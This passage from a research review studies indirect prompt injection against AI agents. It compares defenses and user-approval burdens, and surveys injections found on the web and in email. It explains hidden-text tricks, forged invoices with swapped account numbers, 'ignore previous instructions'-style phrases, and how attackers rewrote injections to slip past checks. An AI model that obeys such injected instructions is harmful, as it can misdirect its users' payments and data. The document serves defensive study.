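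That labelling is done by a language model reading text that an attacker may have written, and the grounding and entailment checks also depend on a model's judgement. ARGUS offers no guarantee like that of FIDES, whose labels come from a program that a document's wording can't influence. The backward search helps with claims that should have support elsewhere, such as an appeal to a policy, but much less with a plain fact like an account number. Even when a bill is genuine, nothing the agent read before opening it supports the supplier's account number, so ARGUS has to either accept the number on the bill or refuse the payment.

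Even so, ARGUS's labeller has an easier job than an ordinary detector. Its input includes the user's request and what the agent has already read, and a false alarm has no effect unless an action depends on the flagged span. In the tests without an attack, ARGUS blocked at least one action in 7.5% of tasks, or three in 40. The ablation also shows that ARGUS's protection doesn't come from the labels alone, since each of the other checks stopped some attacks that the rest missed.

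Weng and colleagues then gave the attack writers a full description of ARGUS, including its prompts and a record of how it had handled each case. The attack writers rewrote every injection to get past whichever check had stopped it. The attack success rate rose only from 3.8% to 5.9%, or from 12 cases to 19. Most of the increase came from messages passed between agents, where the rate rose from 2.5% to 15%. Agents normally use these messages to report what someone else wants or has approved, so a false report looks routine.

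ARGUS did well against informed attackers, but these attackers had to commit to one final version of each injection. Weng and colleagues didn't test ARGUS against repeated revision, which was very effective in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

### Asking the user

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that strict isolation blocks honest requests, and the blocked banking tasks in the FIDES tests confirm this. The usual reply is that the agent can show the user a blocked action, such as a payment, and ask for approval instead of refusing. Commercial agents already do this. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the coding assistant GitHub Copilot Chat runs read-only tools without asking but asks the user before running others.

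Kolluri and colleagues measured the burden that agents place on people by counting how often an agent would need to ask for approval. They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to strict designs, because those designs had to finish every task without help, while the undefended agent could take any action as if someone had approved it. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the security policies and tries to avoid steps that need approval. The table gives results on AgentDojo with GPT-5, the strongest model they tested.

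| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Ordinary agent with labels, asks only when a policy fails | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

Across AgentDojo's 97 tasks, the ordinary agent needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while PRUDENTIA needed about one for every eleven. An agent that can prove most of its actions safe has less reason to interrupt, so strict rules can be less inconvenient than they seem. PRUDENTIA costs more to run. With GPT-4o, it cost 3.9 cents per banking task, about ten times as much as the ordinary labelled agent.

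Kolluri and colleagues assumed that the person would approve every correct action and stop every attack. Real people tire of prompts and start approving them without reading, which is known as confirmation fatigue. The study therefore measured how often an agent asks for approval but not how often the person answers wrongly, which matters more when an injection blends in. A careful user might question a request to pay a "service charge" to an unfamiliar account, but would probably approve one to pay $80 for electricity, even if the account number is wrong.

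PRUDENTIA avoids some approvals by asking the user to endorse a document instead of each action. If an email contains ten to-do items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This works badly against blended injections, because a user who endorses the electricity bill also endorses the added line, perhaps without having seen it, and the agent may then make both payments without asking again. Approving each payment separately would at least show the user the second one. Endorsement seems suitable for documents that outsiders can't edit, and separate approval for payments and messages that leave the organisation.

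Kolluri and colleagues advise designers to show where the data in a request came from and whether it is trusted, using labels that an attacker can't alter. For the bill, a useful prompt would show that the account number came from the emailed document and doesn't match any earlier payment.

### Checking through a second channel

Comparing a payment with earlier ones is a check, and often a better one than asking the user. A payment system can keep a list of the user's established payees. It would release the $80 to the supplier without asking and hold both the service charge and the payment to a replaced account. This resolves the dilemma that makes CaMeL and FIDES fail on the electricity bill. The payee no longer has to come from either the user's request or the untrusted document, because the system only needs the bill to match a record that the attacker can't edit.

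Weng and colleagues recommend similar measures for the forged invoices that ARGUS can't catch, including signed records, checks with the issuer and comparison across documents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian favour having the model reason about whether an action suits the situation while a separate layer verifies the claims the model relies on. None of these studies measured how many attacks such checks would stop or how many honest payments they would delay. Delays should be rare for regular bills and more common for new suppliers.

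Even established suppliers sometimes change banks, and a notice of the change can be genuine or forged. The user can check by calling the supplier on a number from an old bill or the supplier's website, because anyone who can replace the account number on a bill can also replace the phone number.

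## Injections found on the web and in email

Several groups have searched live web pages and email for injected instructions and found thousands, mostly crude commands hidden from human readers. Nearly all of these searches began by looking for crude commands, so they can't show whether injections that blend in are rare outside the laboratory.

### Searching the web for known phrases

In the most detailed search, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) went through 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and searched for all of them at once. They also considered using trained detectors or perplexity, but both were too slow at that scale.

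The search produced 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, including tutorials, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers kept a match only if it worked as an instruction to an AI system rather than merely quoting or describing one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages came from only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) in the sample, partly because a site's operator can put the same line on every page.

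Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that index internet-connected servers, raised the total to 15,387 injections. The extra cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched a phrase.

Google published a similar scan in April 2026. Its researchers searched several monthly Common Crawl archives for well-known phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They reported a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 but did not say how many they found.

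The same month, the security company Forcepoint published a much smaller collection, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which describes ten cases found through four trigger phrases. Sewani notes that security writers use the same phrases to explain attacks, so a phrase search can't distinguish attacks from writing about them. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 article from the research team at Palo Alto Networks, is an example of such writing. It opens with a visible, honest instruction to AI agents to treat its contents as educational and not to follow the commands it discusses.

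Unit 42 describes thirteen cases, including an attack on an advertising reviewer. It also gives percentages from the company's monitoring data but doesn't state how many pages they cover. One of its cases, a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through PayPal, is on a website that Sewani also lists, so the two collections overlap.

| Source | How the researchers found the pages | Injections reported | Visible to a human reader |
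|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 3,963 phrases, then manual review | 15,387 | 236 |
| Google | Well-known phrases, then Gemini, then manual review | No total given | No share given |
| Sewani | Four phrases | 10 | 1 |
| Unit 42 | Company monitoring data | 12 numbered cases | 2 |

### How much of it was hidden

About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in places a browser never displays. Roughly half of all confirmed injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends ahead of a page. Others were in code comments or in data meant for search engines. Many agents never receive the headers, so some of these injections may go unread.

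The remaining 4,608 injections were in ordinary page elements. When the researchers loaded those pages in January 2026, they found 2,703 injections hidden by formatting, such as text in the background colour, and 236 that were visible. Most of the rest had disappeared. Overall, almost 88% of the injections were hidden and 1.5% were visible.

Unit 42 reports a much higher visible share, 37.8%, but the two figures count different things. Unit 42's figure is a share of the delivery methods in its own monitoring data, and one page can use many methods. For example, the page aimed at the advertising reviewer contained 24 separate attempts, which its author had labelled by technique in the code.

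Visible text doesn't necessarily blend in, either. Sewani's one visible case was a command to delete files, in a box on an ordinary page. Unit 42 classes 85.2% of the persuasion methods it saw as social engineering, but this category is very broad and isn't limited to careful deception like that in the restructuring email. It includes a hidden line telling the model to drop its instructions and print "cabbage" five million times.

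One of Unit 42's visible cases does fit its page well. A site impersonating a betting company has a footer that calls it the official site for India and the only one to trust. Many genuine companies write something similar, so the wording gives little sign that the claim is false, though a reader who knows the real company's address can tell.

### What the authors wanted

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by aim. Some had more than one, so the counts add up to more than the total.

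| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it output nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, person or business | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

In 78% of cases, the site's own operator had placed the instruction. Comments and other user posts accounted for only 1.4%. The typical author in this survey is therefore a site owner who objects to automated visitors. Such an owner has little reason to imitate the surrounding prose, because only the machine needs to read the instruction.

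Google's researchers also found many pranks and attempts to deter crawlers, along with instructions to promote businesses. They saw few attempts at data theft, and those were unsophisticated. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani, however, suspects organised tooling because different sites share templates. In the Common Crawl data, just 54 templates cover 95% of the injections, but people can copy a line they have seen online without coordinating.

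To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the pages to 13 models and asked for summaries. The models followed the injected instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received the HTML. Some HTML runs failed because the page was too long for the model, but excluding those raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%. The researchers attribute the difference to HTML showing the model that a line is hidden, whereas plain text presents it like any other sentence on the page. An agent's own software can therefore help an injection blend in by converting the page to plain text.

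### Fraudulent email with an instruction behind it

Some attackers combine ordinary email fraud with hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. *Threat Spotlight* (2025), from the email security company Barracuda, reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails. Mascellino summarises a newer campaign that Barracuda described in October 2026. The sample email looked like routine internal correspondence from a public-sector domain, with the same mailbox as sender and recipient. It included a password-protected attachment and the password. Anyone who opened the attachment risked malware or stolen credentials. If the recipient ignored the email, the hidden text could still make an AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

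The visible part of this email blends in, but the instruction is only hidden. Software that removes hidden text before the assistant reads the email would stop the injection but not the fraud against the human reader.

Another of Barracuda's examples is an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to include in its summary a priority action to change a supplier's payment details. If the assistant complies, the employee sees the change as one more item in a list written by their own software, so the attacker doesn't need to write a convincing request.

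Researchers at Sublime Security, another email security company, more often see hidden text that contains no instruction. Bertiger and Wescott describe a fake cloud-storage renewal notice that hides the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size type, and a fake health insurance announcement that hides a passage from a romance novel in nearly the same colour as the background. The hidden text is meant to make an AI filter classify the message as harmless. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports that Barracuda has identified more than a million phishing emails using this technique.

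These emails aren't prompt injections, because the added text doesn't tell the model to do anything. But they do show attackers making malicious messages resemble harmless mail on a large scale, which lowers the limit on how well they can be detected. The resemblance holds only for the message as a whole. A romance novel is out of place in an insurance notice, and Sublime's AI analyst flagged that email partly because the story was irrelevant. Comparing each passage with the rest of the message is therefore a good way to detect this attack.

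Bertiger and Wescott say that injections with the familiar order to ignore previous instructions make up less than 1% of what they see. They expect attacks on AI mailbox assistants to remain uncommon until more people use them. That forecast is a good reason to think tailored injections are also uncommon in email for now, but it is based on attackers' incentives rather than a count of injections.

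### How BrowseSafe++ gathered its pages

The BrowseSafe++ collection started from real browsing. Chen and colleagues drew on pages that a deployed browsing agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The agent's operators already ran two checks on those pages, a language-model classifier and 25 text patterns. The researchers took every page the classifier had flagged, about 603,000, and up to 3,000 pages a day that matched a pattern. They then narrowed these down:

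| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidate pages | 1,152,315 |
| Duplicates removed | 1,092,957 |
| At least four of six model votes for an injection | 58,036 |
| Private details replaced and page checked | 48,092 |
| Injection confirmed in every page format | 33,561 |
| Final review | 32,187 |

The other 6,488 pairs in the finished collection came from its predecessor, BrowseSafe.

The figure of 58,036 doesn't show how common injections are, because Chen and colleagues don't give the total number of pages the agent read, flagged or not. The daily cap on pattern matches also kept some candidates out of the count. The researchers removed only duplicate pages, so a site that repeats one line on a thousand different pages could add a thousand to the count.

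The voting models agreed on 58,036 of the 1,092,957 distinct candidates, or 5.3%, but the candidates were all pages that already looked suspicious. The other 94.7% must be mostly false alarms, as expected when attacks are rare, though some may be real injections that the models missed. The voting results don't show which are which, and well-blended injections are the most likely to be missed.

In later stages, a model rewrote the text around each injection to protect privacy. If a pair failed the format checks, the researchers moved the injection elsewhere on the page and tried again. They also dropped pairs if the checking model kept flagging the clean version as suspicious, which would tend to remove legitimate pages that resemble attacks. So although the wording of the injections is authentic, the finished pages show only approximately how well the originals fitted their surroundings.

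In 24.4% of the final pairs, the injection and its page have no language in common. Usually the injection is in English and the page is in another language. Whoever wrote these injections evidently didn't adapt them to the page. But an English command in the middle of a Turkish article is unusually easy to notice, so such mismatches may make up a larger share of the collection than of injections on the web.

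### Rarely found is not the same as rare

Neither the workshop line giving an 11 a.m. start nor a forged electricity bill contains any of the phrases that researchers searched for. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails avoid such phrases by design, so a phrase search would probably miss them too. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and warn that it may leave out implicit, obfuscated and non-English injections.

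The searches also affected the findings about style. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections they collected directly tried to replace the model's task. Many of their search phrases were commands to do that, so the searches were more likely to find injections of this kind. The figure is accurate for their collection but may not hold for injections in general.

Google's second step could also miss context-aware injections. Gemini judged whether each suspicious passage was part of the document's narrative or "suspiciously out of place". This was a sensible way to remove false alarms, because many of the matches were articles about injection. But a context-aware injection is, almost by definition, one that doesn't look out of place, so even one that contained a search phrase could pass as part of the narrative.

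A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 injections exist, of which 800 are blatant and 200 blend in. A first filter flags 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the others, leaving 720 and 20. A panel of models then confirms 90% of the blatant ones and 30% of the others, leaving 648 and 6. Blended injections have gone from 20% of the total to 0.9%. In general:

observed odds = true odds × (share of blended injections found / share of blatant injections found)

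Chen and colleagues labelled 398 of their 38,675 injections as stealthy, or about 1%. If their process found stealthy and blatant injections equally easily, the true share is also about 1%. With the detection rates in the example, it would be about 22%. Nobody has measured the real detection rates, so the data fit either figure. The stealthy label doesn't exactly match blending in, and some of the 398 may come from the older BrowseSafe collection, but both problems are smaller than the uncertainty about what the filters missed.

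The 32% increase Google reported has the same limitation. It is useful evidence about injections that contain the familiar phrases, because the researchers used the same method on several archives. But if attackers switched from those phrases to tailored prose, the count would fall even though the attacks continued.

Researchers could estimate the missing share by planting harmless test injections of both kinds in the stream of pages and counting how many their filters catch. Reading a random sample of unflagged pages is more direct but would take a lot of work. If reviewers read 10,000 pages and found no injections, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 3 in 10,000. That limit is 37 times the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found with phrases.

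Reviewers would also have to recognise the attack. A seller's description that steers an agent towards a product may look like ordinary marketing. A bill with a replaced account number contains no instruction to an AI system, so it fails the test Khodayari and colleagues used to confirm an injection. If an agent paid it, the company would probably record the loss as invoice fraud.

Context-aware injections may still be rare. They take more effort than copying a template, and until recently few agents could do anything valuable for a thief. Most people whose injections the surveys found wanted to annoy or repel crawlers, which requires no subtlety. These are reasons to expect fewer tailored attacks, but they don't establish how many exist.

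### Few documented cases of misled agents

Very few public reports document visible text that blended into its surroundings and misled someone's agent outside a test. The closest case is the restructuring email reported to OpenAI, but its success rate comes from testing. The web surveys and email reports describe attempts but don't identify anyone whose agent followed the injected instructions. Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed advertising reviewer, although the page it found was clearly built to fool one.

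This scarcity is also hard to interpret, because injections that fit the surrounding document may go unreported. A user may report the odd output that a crude injection produces, such as a page of random numbers, but an agent that follows a fitting injection gives an answer that looks right. If the workshop audience arrives an hour late, the organiser is likely to blame a typing error in the notes.

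Companies could look for injections that blend in by tracing harm back to its source. When an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, an investigator should be able to use the agent's log to find which document supplied the account number, then check who wrote it. This would find attacks that phrase searches and classifiers had missed, as long as somebody noticed the loss.
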